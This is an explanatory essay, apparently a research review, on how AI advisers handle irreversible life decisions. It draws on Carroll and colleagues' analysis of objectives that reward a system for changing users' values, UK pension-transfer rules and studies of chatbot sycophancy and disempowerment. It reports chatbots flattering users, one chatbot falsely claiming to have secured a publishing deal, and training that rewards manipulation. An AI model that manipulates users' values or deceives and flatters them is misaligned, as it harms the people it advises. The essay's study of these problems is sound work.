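Doing nothing scores 0, so an objective that counts three or more steps favours turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even though he objects at the start.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for a person who has two possible sets of values and can't return to the first once she changes. If the long-run average score after the change is higher than the best average available without it, changing her will always score higher over a long enough horizon.

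The same thing happens with Ana. If each year is scored by the values she holds that year, the move is worth −5 over one year, 3 over two and 67 over ten. A longer horizon lets an adviser account for harm that builds up slowly, but it also makes it worthwhile to change the person's values. Shortening the horizon isn't safe either. Clickbait pleases users at once but erodes their trust later, so a system that plans only one step ahead will always choose it, while one that plans further ahead will not.

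The numbers in Bob's case could also describe a boy who hates piano lessons until he has had a few and then loves them, so they don't establish that Bob's original values are the right ones, even if that seems obvious from his story. Carroll and colleagues stress that changing the story can make the influence look desirable while the mathematics stays the same. A system that has only the numbers may therefore be unable to work out which values should count.

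### Eight objectives for Ana's adviser

Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for choosing whose values count. The table applies them to Ana, assuming that staying scores 0 by any of her values and that she would stay if the adviser did nothing.

| Objective | Values that score the move | Ana's result | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those she holds each year | −5 + 9 × 8 = 67 | Go |
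| Final reward | Those she holds at the end | 10 × 8 = 80 | Go |
| Initial reward | Those she holds today | 10 × (−5) = −50 | Stay |
| Natural shifts | Those she would have held without the adviser | −50 | Stay |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she holds each year, but the adviser may not alter how they develop | Forbidden | Stay |
| Myopic reward | Those she holds now, for the next year only | −5 | Stay |
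| Privileged reward | Those that somebody has declared correct | −50 or 80 | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | All of them, and none may rate the result below having no adviser | Forbidden | Stay |

Real-time and final reward both give the adviser an incentive to change Ana. Final reward is more dangerous because it ignores her initial objections. It favours the move even over a single year, since she would rate that year at 8 in retrospect. Carroll and colleagues think standard chatbot training resembles this objective, because people compare answers after reading them, which leaves room for flattery. Feedback gathered years later has the same weakness over a longer period. In their example, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. If the assistant is trained for her eventual satisfaction, soothing her worries about her health may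 work better than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied, but in a way that would have horrified her at the start.

Scoring everything by Ana's initial values removes the adviser's direct reward for changing them, but it also holds her to those values. If she moved anyway and was happy, the adviser would still be steering her toward moving back nine years later. A therapy chatbot built this way would keep encouraging any unhealthy patterns of thought its user endorsed on the first day.

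Optimizing for a person's initial reward can even push him away from his initial values. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate it if he became one. An assistant that serves his initial ambition persuades him to write poetry, then keeps him writing even though he rates every further step at −10.

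Under the natural-shifts objective, the adviser scores each year by the values Ana would have had by then without its advice, rather than by her values today. Suppose there is an 80% chance that she would move unaided. In later years, she would then have an 80% chance of holding the values she would acquire abroad, so a year there scores 0.8 × 8 − 0.2 × 5 = 5.4. The ten years come to −5 + 9 × 5.4 = 43.6, and the adviser tells her to go. It does so whenever the chance that she would have moved anyway exceeds about 43%. This adviser therefore encourages people to do what they were already likely to do. It also can't value any improvement in Ana's outlook beyond what would have happened without it.

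Constrained real-time reward forbids any influence. If Ana has an 80% chance of moving without advice, the adviser has to keep it at exactly 80%, which rules out saying almost anything useful about the job. In most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, doing nothing is the only policy this objective allows. Myopic reward is less strict, but it permits clickbait and misses any harm that builds up over time.

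Someone who is sure which values are correct can use privileged reward. A well-known proposal uses what the person would want if she knew more, thought faster and were more the person she wished to be. Nobody can observe what she would want under those conditions, so a developer would have to guess. The problem in Derek's case can also arise, since serving the chosen values may require changing the person.

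Carroll and colleagues designed ParetoUD to allow influence when it is clearly good. It rules out any policy that would be worse than having no adviser by any set of values Ana holds or could come to hold. From the remaining policies, it picks one for which every alternative that is better by one set of values is worse by another. Suppose the firm also lets Ana work from home and visit once a month, which she would rate at 1 a year by her present values and at 3 by the values she would acquire abroad. The adviser can recommend this arrangement but not the permanent move, which she rates at −50 by her present values.

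This objective mostly protects whatever would have happened anyway, though it seems a sensible protection for Ana. If she had been about to leave, the adviser could not talk her out of it either, because under the values she would acquire abroad, ten years there scores 80 and staying scores 0. Carroll and colleagues call this objective overly restrictive for the same reason.

They conclude that designers must choose between systems so cautious that they favour inaction and systems that rely on a contestable judgement about which influence is acceptable. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help each other acceptably without a theory that settles these questions. Their examples are tiny and assume that everybody's possible values are known, so they prove that each objective can fail but don't show how often it would. The assumption that staying is neutral is also doubtful,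 because ten more years at home will change Ana too. Rushton observes that someone who decides in her early twenties never to risk a transformative experience will be a different person by middle age.

### Penalising shifts in preference

A designer who can't decide which values are right might still try to stop a system from moving them. Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell proposed a way to do this for recommenders in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). It has three steps:

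1. Train a model on records of past use to predict how users' preferences would change under a recommender that nobody has released yet.
2. Compare the prediction with a change considered safe, such as the way preferences would have developed without the system's interference.
3. Subtract a penalty from the recommender's objective for the difference.

Suppose politics makes up 30% of a user's interests and would make up 35% next year without the recommender. If a planned ranking would raise it to 60%, the penalty applies to the extra 25 percentage points. In simulations, recommenders trained with this penalty avoided manipulative behaviour and still attracted engagement. Because the users were simulated, the researchers could check the estimated preferences against the true ones, which nobody can do on a real platform.

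The 2024 paper, which shares three authors with the 2022 paper, partly criticises this approach. It lists the 2022 method as close to the natural-shifts objective, with the same faults. The penalty is the same for a shift into extremism as for a growing love of chamber music if both are equally far from the predicted path. It also doesn't rule out harmful influence, because the values a person would have developed on her own may favour it, as Derek's ambition did. Like the penalties on lost options, it needs a baseline, which is hard to define for people who have used recommenders for most of their lives.

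The method still seems useful as a measurement. If a company learned that a new ranking would double its users' interest in conspiracy theories, it would have a reason to investigate before release, even if it never used the result as a penalty. The penalty would work badly for Ana's adviser, because emigrating changes people's values no matter who recommends it. The adviser would lose points for supporting any big decision, including a good one.

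### When advice makes an open question look like a menu

All of these proposals assume that Ana's possible values are known, or that a model could estimate them. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, by Eugene Yu Ji, argues that this is often a mistake, because someone making a big decision is still working out what she wants. An AI system can hide this from her by offering a ranked list. She picks an option and feels that she has chosen a life, but the system has already decided what counts as success, which futures are realistic and which ones to leave out.

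Ji uses two of Ullmann-Margalit's terms for what may happen instead of a real choice. In *conversion*, a person takes on a new outlook that she had no proper chance to question. In *drift*, she makes one small decision after another without noticing that together they commit her. Ana's adviser might suggest a month's trial, then a three-month extension, then subletting her flat. Each step is easy to defend, but no one ever asks her whether she wants to emigrate.

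A forecast can mislead in a similar way. Suppose the adviser tells Ana that she has an 82% chance of being satisfied abroad. Even if the number is accurate, it makes her choice look like a bet on something she already values, when part of the question is whether she wants to become someone who would be satisfied there. Adding a margin of error doesn't address that question, because it only shows how far off the number might be.

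Ji's opening case is a security guard in Guangdong who wrote poetry between twelve-hour shifts. Over several months, a chatbot praised his poems, then claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and told him where to meet the agent, who never came. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office to ask for an explanation. A truthful chatbot would have prevented most of the harm. A better example, because it involves no lies, is a student who picks computer science on an AI system's advice just as AI reduces the number of junior programming jobs.

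The argument is conceptual, and Ji doesn't measure how often advice has these effects. Friends, parents and careers offices also present a few paths as the sensible ones, and Ji accepts that outside influence is unavoidable. The particular danger Ji sees in AI is that its speed and apparent coherence can make a future feel chosen before the person has tested it. The danger is greatest for people who have nobody else to ask and couldn't easily recover from a mistake.

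Ji argues that AI systems and the institutions that use them should disclose what prediction can't settle and which values a recommendation assumes. They should fit advice to the person's circumstances, including how well she could absorb a failure. They should also keep alternatives visible and help people return to options that earlier advice closed off, for example by recording the assumptions behind that advice and offering second chances.

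Ji wants evaluators to ask whether a system widens or narrows a person's ability to form and revise her own aims. Making that ability a training objective, as these demands could suggest, would require a way to measure it, and a count of alternatives mentioned or doubts expressed would be another proxy. An adviser could score well by giving Ana more possibilities than she could consider.

An adviser can't avoid having an objective, because developers train every chatbot towards something. Refusing to discuss big decisions would do most harm to the people Ji worries about, who have the fewest other sources of advice. A more workable reading is that the adviser should have an objective for the parts of the question that have correct answers, but none for the final choice. Developers can reward it for being right about Ana's salary, her visa and the terms on which she could return. It can also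 tell her that she would probably dislike the move by her present standards but like it by the ones she would acquire, and that no calculation can settle which standards she should use.

The developer would have to keep this arrangement in place during training. If people rated whole conversations by how pleased Ana was with her decision, they would bring back the final-reward objective, and training would again reward the adviser for changing what she wants.

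## Putting the safeguard in rules and conversation

No calculation can tell Ana which of her values to use, but the adviser still has to reply when she asks about the job. On one view, irreversible choices call for a different procedure rather than an extra term in the adviser's objective. The adviser asks what she stands to lose, warns her if she may not know, suggests a delay or a trial, or brings in another person. Then she decides. Financial advisers in the UK already follow a procedure like this when a client wants to give up a guaranteed pension, and it has failed badly at least once.

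### Giving up a guaranteed pension

Some British workplace pensions promise members an income for life, whatever happens to share prices. Before retiring, a member can usually exchange that promise for a sum of money, which goes into another pension for her to invest and draw on. That money can run out, and she can't exchange it back for the promised income.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, sets the rules for advice on such transfers. Under the FCA's *COBS 19.1 Pension transfers, conversions, and opt-outs*, which it last updated in June 2026, a firm should start by assuming that a transfer is unsuitable. It should change its mind only if it can clearly demonstrate, on current evidence, that the transfer is in the client's best interests. Its other duties include these:

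- It looks at the income the client needs in retirement, how she feels about losing a certain income, whether she is likely to dip into the money early, and whether she could get what she wants in some other way.
- It gives her a *transfer value comparator*, which sets the sum on offer beside the estimated cost of buying the same income from an insurer.
- Before it recommends a transfer, it obtains evidence that she can demonstrate that she understands the risks.
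- A pension transfer specialist gives the advice or checks all of it, and a specialist who checks it should agree in writing before the client sees it.

Suppose the scheme offers £300,000 and the same income would cost £420,000 to buy. The comparator shows the client that she would be giving up £120,000 of value. Nobody sells replacements for Ana's post or her friendships, so her adviser can't put a similar figure on losing them. For the post, the closest her adviser can come is to ask how long she would need to find another as good and what she would earn in the meantime.

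The client can still reject the advice. The FCA's *Instructions for Defined Benefit* calls her an "insistent client". If she takes her case to a firm that only arranges transfers, that firm must warn her that she is acting against advice and ask whether she understands the consequences. The firm may go ahead if she does. Otherwise, it must refuse and send her back to the adviser for an explanation. This procedure stops people who misunderstand the choice but not those who disagree with the adviser, which is roughly where Feinberg drew the line on paternalism.

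### How much evidence a presumption demands

A presumption works as a threshold. Suppose a transfer would suit 20 of every 100 people who ask about one, and a wrong transfer does three times as much harm as missing a suitable one. A firm should then recommend a transfer only if the chance that it suits the client is above 75%, where the expected harms of the two mistakes are equal.

Before the adviser knows anything about a client, the odds are 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. A chance of 75% means odds of 3 to 1, so the evidence has to multiply the odds by 12. Each fact multiplies them by the ratio between how common it is among people whom a transfer suits and how common it is among everyone else. With made-up frequencies:

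| Fact about the client | Share of people whom a transfer suits | Share of everyone else | Odds multiply by | Chance that a transfer suits her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | – | 20% |
| Wants more control over her money | 50% | 50% | 1 | 20% |
| Has other secure income that covers her needs | 60% | 15% | 4 | 50% |
| Is seriously ill | 24% | 1% | 24 | 86% |

The wish for control makes no difference here because it is equally common in both groups. Other secure income makes a transfer more plausible, but the presumption still holds. Serious illness overcomes it, since someone who expects to die soon gets little from an income for life. The FCA also considers some reasons too weak. For example, a client's wish for a wider choice of investments can't alone justify a firm moving her into a personal pension when a suitable workplace scheme would accept her money.

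In a single yes-or-no decision, the presumption has the same effect as a penalty. If a good transfer gains the client 1 and a bad one loses her 1, subtracting 0.5 from the value of every transfer also gives a threshold of 75%. But the adviser learns nothing about the client from the subtraction. A firm that has to overcome a presumption must look for evidence and write it down, and the client can read its reasons and dispute them. Ana couldn't dispute the 12 units deducted from her job offer because the deduction was hidden.

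### What happened to the steelworkers

The presumption was in the rules by July 2012, but it did not protect members of the British Steel Pension Scheme from unsuitable advice. In 2017 Tata Steel, which owned the steelworks, was separating from the scheme. Members had until the end of the year to choose between a new scheme with less generous terms and the national fund that takes over failed pensions. Many distrusted both, and about 8,000 transferred their money out instead. The FCA later found that the advice was unsuitable in nearly half of the cases it reviewed, a much higher share than for other pension transfers.

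Many advisers at the time charged a fee only if the transfer went ahead. At a fee of 2%, for example, a £400,000 transfer earns the adviser £8,000 if the client leaves the scheme and nothing if she stays. An adviser who charges this way must start from the presumption like any other adviser, but he also judges whether the evidence has overcome it.

The FCA once proposed weakening the presumption. Ellis, in *FCA proposes to drop unsuitable DB transfer assumption*, reported a plan to replace it with a statement that keeping a guaranteed pension would probably be best for most people. The FCA eventually kept the presumption, and from October 2020 it also banned most fees that depend on the transfer going ahead, except for clients in serious ill health or serious financial hardship.

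A chatbot trained on approval ratings is in a similar position to the adviser with the £8,000 fee. If users rate encouragement more highly than doubt, training rewards encouragement, and the same chatbot decides whether Ana's situation calls for caution. British Steel suggests that a presumption needs outside support, with adviser pay that doesn't depend on the recommendation and a second person who checks the advice.

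### What AI companies ask of their chatbots

In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI says that people now bring ChatGPT "deeply personal decisions". It had described how it wanted to handle these a few weeks earlier, in *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). If someone asks "Should I break up with my boyfriend?", ChatGPT "shouldn't give you an answer". It should ask questions and weigh the pros and cons with them, which OpenAI calls "guiding—not deciding". OpenAI says it cares more about whether people did what they came for than about time spent or clicks. It also tracks whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, which is weak evidence that a decision went well.

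The October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI's fuller account of how its models should behave, gives each instruction a level of authority (OpenAI, 2025). Nobody can override the "root" rules, which mostly prohibit serious harm. Users can override some defaults by asking, and they can override "guidelines" without asking, because the model may infer from the context or past conversations that they would want something else. OpenAI prefers to put as many instructions as possible at this lowest level, partly to avoid paternalism. If "mention what can't be undone" were a guideline, Ana could switch it off by writing "just the pay, please", and perhaps by having preferred short answers in the past. This respects her wishes, but people in a hurry to resign may also be the ones who most need the reminder.

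Two additions from autumn 2025 are more relevant to Ana's problem. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company added principles in September for agents, systems that can act in the world. Agents should minimise and disclose irreversible actions and prefer reversible ones. These principles would apply if Ana told ChatGPT to send her resignation letter. They less clearly apply if she only asks for advice and then sends the letter herself, although she loses her post either way. In October, OpenAI added a root-level section on supporting people's ties to the wider world, with examples about loneliness and relationship advice. An adviser that followed it would have some reason to care about Ana's friendships even when she asks only about work.

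According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The revision also changes the guidance on side effects and adds guidance on memory and personalisation. Memory and personalisation matter for advice because a chatbot that remembers Ana's partner from an earlier conversation can ask about him.

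Anthropic takes a similar position in its January 2026 constitution for its Claude models. It asks Claude to give weight to a person's long-term flourishing as well as her immediate wants, and to respect her right to make her own decisions about her life. It accepts people relying on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection.

Both companies leave much more to judgement than the FCA does. A pension firm has to produce the comparator, keep records and involve a specialist whether or not it thinks the case is difficult. OpenAI advises people to check important health, legal and financial decisions with a qualified expert, but it leaves the user to find one. Relying on judgement has advantages, because a chatbot answers questions about everything from haircuts to emigration and no fixed checklist would fit them all. But an outsider can't easily tell whether the chatbot used any judgement.

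### A more detailed draft

Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* (2026) offers more specific wording that companies could adopt. Its author spent a couple of days on it and calls the conclusions "very tentative". In the draft, the AI advises the user but leaves the decision to her. It asks for missing context, and if she names two options, it looks for others between them. When a decision is unusually consequential, it can point this out and question whether she should make it quickly, alone or with only the information she has. If it raises something she didn't ask about, it says that this is a separate point. If she still wants help with a plan it disagrees with, it states its view once and then helps, unless the plan is harmful.

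The Forethought draft and OpenAI's statement about the boyfriend differ on whether an AI should answer at all. The draft says an AI with enough context should give a recommendation to someone who asks for one. This seems right for much of Ana's case. If she has a written right to return and the adviser knows what returning would cost, refusing to say that the move looks sensible would only deprive her of useful advice. A question about a break-up is different, because the adviser usually hears only one side of the story and can't check it.

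The author developed this wording by imagining people asking an AI for advice and working out how it should reply. The note gives four such questions and compares the replies the author hoped for with those from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

| Who asks | What the author hoped for | Verdict on the chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Head of an AI company, about pausing development | More options, likely biases, a better process | "Fairly bad"; detailed analysis that rarely challenged the process |
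| Senate aide, about which health bills to promote | An open mention of a valuable but unglamorous pandemic bill | A couple mentioned its benefits, but only in passing |
| Executive, about dividing computing power between teams | Questions about the rushed process | Too opinionated and too absorbed in detail |
| Product manager at a bank, about a change of career | A question about what is behind the wish to leave | "Ok", with too little exploration |

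This is one person's opinion of a few replies, and only the last question is about the asker's own life. Even the author's ideal reply to the product manager never asks about savings or whether the bank would rehire the person, though it lists starting a company among the options and suggests part-time consulting as a trial step. A general instruction to consider the stakes may therefore not be enough to make an adviser ask how the person could reverse the choice.

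The draft also includes a rule of thumb that an adviser should question how someone sees a decision if that person would thank the adviser for it, now or in hindsight. The rule works when someone has forgotten a notice period. But if a move would change Ana's values, she might be grateful in hindsight whichever way the adviser had pushed her.

### Two replies to Ana

An adviser that answers only Ana's question might write:

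> Yes. On the figures in your offer, your pay next year will be 10 units higher than in your present job.

An adviser that follows a procedure for irreversible choices might write:

> Yes, on the figures in your offer, your pay next year will be 10 units higher than in your present job. You didn't ask about this, but you'd be resigning from a permanent post, and those can be hard to get back. Do you know whether your employer would take you back if the move didn't work out? If you don't know, I'd find out before you hand in your notice. You could also ask the new firm how long it can hold the offer, and whether you could work there for a month first. If your partner would be coming with you, I'd also ask what work he could find there. If you've already been through all this, you can ignore it, and I'll help you with the paperwork.

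The second reply answers her question first, then adds a warning without recommending for or against the move. It warns her mainly because she would have to resign from a permanent post and has said nothing about coming back. It also does so because she hasn't resigned yet, so the warning can still help her.

The threshold for mentioning a risk should be much lower than the threshold for advising against a choice. In the earlier example with a secure offer, Ana loses 10 units if she overlooks the lost post and moves at once instead of waiting a year. If only one in 20 people who ask her question has overlooked it, a warning that corrects the mistake is worth 0.5 units on average, while the burden of reading three sentences is perhaps 0.02. If she were asking about a phone contract with an exit fee of 0.1 units, the warning would be worth 0.005 units, less than the burden of reading it, and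 the adviser should leave it out.

Other facts would change the reply:

| What the adviser knows | What it does |
|---|---|
| Ana has a written right to return within a year | Answers the question about pay and leaves out the warning |
| She says she knows she can't return and accepts it | Answers, and offers help with the move |
| The offer expires tonight | Gives the warning in one sentence and leaves out the trial |
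| After a terrible day, she asks it to send her resignation at eleven at night | Saves a draft and suggests that she read it again in the morning, but sends it if she insists |

Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) describes a more active version, a "guardian angel" that watches a person's email, calendar and messages for choices she may regret. Depending on the severity, it would do nothing, show a small visual cue, ask a gentle question or give an explicit warning. With her agreement, it could also alert someone she trusts. One suggested first product is a filter that offers to hold an angry email until the sender has calmed down. This kind of adviser could catch Ana's resignation letter even if she never asked for advice, but she would have to let it read nearly everything she writes.

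### When people ignore the warning

People skip warnings, especially ones they see every day. If a chatbot had attached a caution to every question about jobs, phones and haircuts, Ana would have stopped reading them long before she asked about emigrating. Forethought expects people to find guardian angels merely annoying until they become very reliable. Limiting warnings to large, irreversible losses helps make them less annoying and less likely to be skipped.

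The adviser can also ask a question that Ana has to answer, much as a pension firm has to obtain evidence that the client understands. It could ask what she would do if she hated the new job by June. If she says she would go back to her old firm, the adviser has found her mistake, whereas she might have skimmed a sentence about irreversibility without noticing that it applied to her. Such questions take more effort from both sides and can feel like an exam, so they suit few decisions. The warning has still succeeded if she understands the risk and moves anyway.

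### When delay does the harm

A procedure that slows people down can hurt those who need to act quickly. Someone with a violent partner may ask a chatbot whether to end the relationship, and a chatbot that always answers with balanced questions could keep them in danger. These procedures also cost money. The RPC, a committee that checks official estimates of what regulation costs, accepted an estimate of £6.8 million a year for the cost of requiring pension transfer advice to include a personal recommendation. Firms can pass these costs on to clients, and some people will then go without advice.

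The presumption should apply against whichever option is harder to reverse, which may be staying. The woman with the violent partner can usually go back if she leaves, but she may not recover from an injury if she stays. The adviser should help her get somewhere safe first and discuss the relationship later. The exceptions to the ban on pension fees follow similar reasoning, because a client who is dying or can't pay her bills may be unable to pay for advice in advance.

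A *cooling-off period* can also reduce what a person loses by waiting, because they act at once and keep a right to cancel. Online shoppers in Britain can usually cancel an order within 14 days of receiving it. An adviser could suggest that Ana ask her employer for the right to withdraw her resignation within a month, or to return within six months. This helps only if she learns something useful before the period ends and her employer agrees to keep the post open.

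### When training works against the procedure

Even when a company writes a good procedure, later training can lead its chatbot to stop following it. OpenAI admits that a 2025 update made ChatGPT too agreeable, so it sometimes told people what sounded nice instead of what would help. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged flattery. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow their developers' published rules, cites the update as an example of a model failing to do so. It also relays OpenAI's explanation, which mentioned changes meant to make better use of user feedback. OpenAI withdrew the update and changed how it uses feedback. NYU Stern's *Friend or Tool?* (2025) cites Oxford research that found that training language models to be warmer made them less reliable.

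The pressure can also be subtler. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that a new version of ChatGPT's everyday model would give fewer unnecessary caveats, and said the change reflected user feedback. Many caveats should go, such as a reminder to see a doctor about a paper cut. But to Ana, impatient to hear about her raise, the sentence about her old post may seem just as unnecessary. If she and thousands of others rate the shorter reply higher, training will remove the warning even though nobody at the company decided to.

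Companies can test for this. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) present OpenAI's tests of how closely its models follow the Model Spec, which they describe as a "north star" that the company is still working towards. A useful test for advice would have the user push back, because a chatbot may mention the lost post in its first reply and drop the subject once Ana sounds annoyed. The chatbot is right to drop it if she has understood the point, but not if she has only repeated that she wants the money, so the test has to distinguish these cases. Raters could also judge the replies after seeing how the choice turned out. Users who want to hear more objections could choose a mode trained for long-term well-being.

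The pension rules suggest a further protection, which is to put part of the procedure outside the adviser's control. A firm that arranges a transfer has to confirm that the client received advice and ask what the recommendation was, even if another firm gave the advice. Software could work the same way. Before an agent sends Ana's resignation letter or moves her savings, a separate program that was never trained on users' ratings could show her what she can't undo and ask her to confirm. This check would work even if the chatbot had spent an hour agreeing with her, but not if she sent the letter from her own email.

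## Can an adviser observe or predict the later costs?

An adviser needs information about a choice's consequences, whether it warns Ana about what she can't undo, puts a value on her old post, models the wear on her friendships or learns from other people's regrets. Ratings given at the time of the conversation are plentiful, but reports from weeks later are scarce, and forecasts of individual lives have mostly been poor.

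### What people approve of at the time

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week of December 2025. They call a person *disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are not really her own, or her actions don't fit her values. They could rarely tell from a transcript what someone values, so they mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to one of these results. For example, a conversation in which a chatbot writes all of someone's messages to her partner has this potential, even if she ends up sending what she would have wanted to say.

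A small AI model first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every mild case as moderate would still meet it.

To see what users thought, Sharma and colleagues ran the same analysis on a separate set of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The table combines the two sets, using Anthropic's rounded frequencies.

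| What the AI could distort | Example of a severe case | How often severe | Approval where there was moderate or severe potential | Approval where the harm seemed to have happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | It confirms a delusion | 1 in 1,300 | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only its moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 | Above average | Below average |

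Severe cases are rare, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them could severely distort someone's beliefs. Problems are more common in conversations about personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

The approval figures are consistent with the earlier shopping experiments, in which customers were happy with a dishonest chatbot until they learned what they had bought. People liked the conversations that put their judgement at risk, but liked them less once they had acted and seen the result. Those who had adopted false beliefs still approved of the conversations, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

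This doesn't prove that users prefer to be disempowered, because they rated whole conversations, nobody knows how they would have rated a different answer, and people who press the button may be unusual. Sharma and colleagues also tested a *preference model*, the program that stands in for human raters during training. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used the preference model to select among them. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as the answers overall. Training with such a model might therefore not make the problem much worse, but it would not remove it.

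### The regrets that a transcript can catch

Sharma and colleagues found signs in about 270 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.018%) that users had acted against their own values on Claude's advice. Typically, they had sent a partner or relative a message Claude had drafted, then come back to say they regretted it. Some wrote "it wasn't me" or that they should have listened to their intuition.

A text message can get an angry reply within minutes, while the conversation is still open. If Ana becomes lonely in her third year abroad, she is unlikely to return to the conversation where she decided to go. This method can therefore detect regret that comes soon after a choice, but it will usually miss regret that takes years to develop. For the same reason, Sharma and colleagues think their figures are probably a lower bound.

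The definition also doesn't cover the omission that matters most to Ana, where an adviser answers her question about pay correctly but mentions nothing else. The rating scale would probably put that conversation at "none", because the adviser gives accurate information and leaves the decision to her. Anthropic's summary of the study gives the example of someone deciding whether to leave a job who starts to give more weight to pay or titles than to the creative work she really values. An answer that covers only pay could have that effect on Ana, but a rater would need to know what she cared about before the conversation to recognise it.

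### Flattery is easier to see than regret

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) looks at advice more directly. In a random sample of a million conversations from March and April 2026, researchers found 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Of these, 26% were about work and careers, and 12% were about relationships.

An automatic grader then checked the conversations for flattery, based on whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position under pressure, praised ideas only as much as they deserved, and spoke frankly. It found flattery in 9% of conversations overall, 25% of those on relationships, and 38% of those on spirituality. The rate was 18% when the user had pushed back, compared with 9% when the user had not. One of Anthropic's examples of flattery is telling someone that leaving a job tomorrow without a plan "sounds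 like the right call".

Anthropic used these findings to write practice scenarios about relationships and trained its next models on them. When giving relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 flattered users half as often as the model before it. The test was hard because the new model had to continue real conversations in which earlier versions had already flattered the user. So much else changed between the two models that Anthropic can't say how much the new scenarios contributed.

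A company can reduce flattery quickly because a grader can see it in the answer itself. But a frank answer can still fail to mention Ana's old post, and a flattering one may happen to recommend the right choice. Anthropic acknowledges that transcripts don't show how people acted on the advice or who they would have asked instead, and suggests interviewing them afterwards.

Some evidence suggests that an AI's flattery affects people other than the user. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied people with real conflicts. According to Sharma and colleagues' summary, those who talked to a flattering AI became less willing to repair the relationship. No rating would capture this second-order effect, because the friend or partner never used the chatbot. However, the finding concerns people's intentions, which may soon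 change.

### What people reported two or three weeks later

Finding out what people do with advice requires going back to ask them. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues did this in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), a study for the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They had 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK, each talk for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, which was then one of the most widely used chatbots.

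The researchers randomly assigned people to nine conditions. In eight of them, people chose to discuss health, careers or relationships with a chatbot. These eight covered every combination of three settings: whether the chatbot's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for concrete steps, and whether the chatbot had personal information about the user. In the ninth, people talked about a hobby or interest. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later.

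By then, 75.6% of those who had received personal advice said they had followed it, compared with 59.5% of those who had talked about hobbies. Having personal information raised the first figure from 73.6% to 77.7%.

The advice made no lasting difference to how people felt. Luettgau and colleagues combined questionnaires on mood, sleep, anxiety, social life and work into one well-being score. Just after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than those who had discussed a hobby, but the gap had disappeared by the follow-up. People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't, but the same was true in the hobby group. A likely explanation is that people who are ready to change something in their lives both follow advice and feel better.

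In the trial, advice on a problem did no more for people's well-being than a chat about gardening or football. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether personal advice from an AI is better or worse than none. Two to three weeks is also too short for most career advice to work, since someone who takes advice to apply for new jobs may not have had an interview by then.

The most important result for Ana is that people followed high-stakes advice more than 60% of the time, about as often as they followed trivial advice. To measure the stakes, the researchers had an AI grader rate the main piece of advice in each conversation by how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take to carry out, then combined the three ratings. If this result holds generally, an adviser can't rely on people to become more careful as a choice becomes harder to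 undo.

The evidence on very large decisions is thin. Luettgau and colleagues left people with "very high" stakes out of their chart because there were only seven, too few for a reliable average. The combined score also mixes irreversibility with effort, so a long but harmless exercise plan could count as fairly high-stakes. The grader's instructions list job changes as "moderately reversible", which is reasonable for most people but wrong for Ana, whose employer will never take her back. A grader that rates types of advice will miss that difference unless the conversation mentions it.

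### Harm that an average can hide

A few people can be much worse off even when the average is zero. Luettgau and colleagues checked for this by counting the people whose symptoms of depression or anxiety became markedly worse. The share was about 6–8% in every condition, so they found no sign that advice harmed a minority.

But the trial could have detected only a large effect. About 240 people from the hobby group came back for the follow-up. If 7% of them got worse for unrelated reasons, that is about 17 people, and a few more or fewer by chance would change the comparison. The margin of error on the difference between the advice groups and the hobby group is about 3.4 percentage points either way. If advice made things worse for an extra 30 people in every 1,000, the trial might well have missed it.

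Rarer disasters are even harder to rule out. If none of the roughly 1,950 people who received advice and came back had lost their home as a result, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 650. At that rate, if a chatbot advised ten million people, about 15,000 of them would lose their homes as a result.

The trial also tested a safer adviser than most people use. A separate program checked every reply and replaced any that looked harmful. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful reply. The trial followed participants up, but they came from the general population and few were in crisis. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about one conversation in 300, and signs of actual harm were more common in those conversations. But transcripts don't show what happens to people afterwards.

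### Five days with a chatbot that knows you

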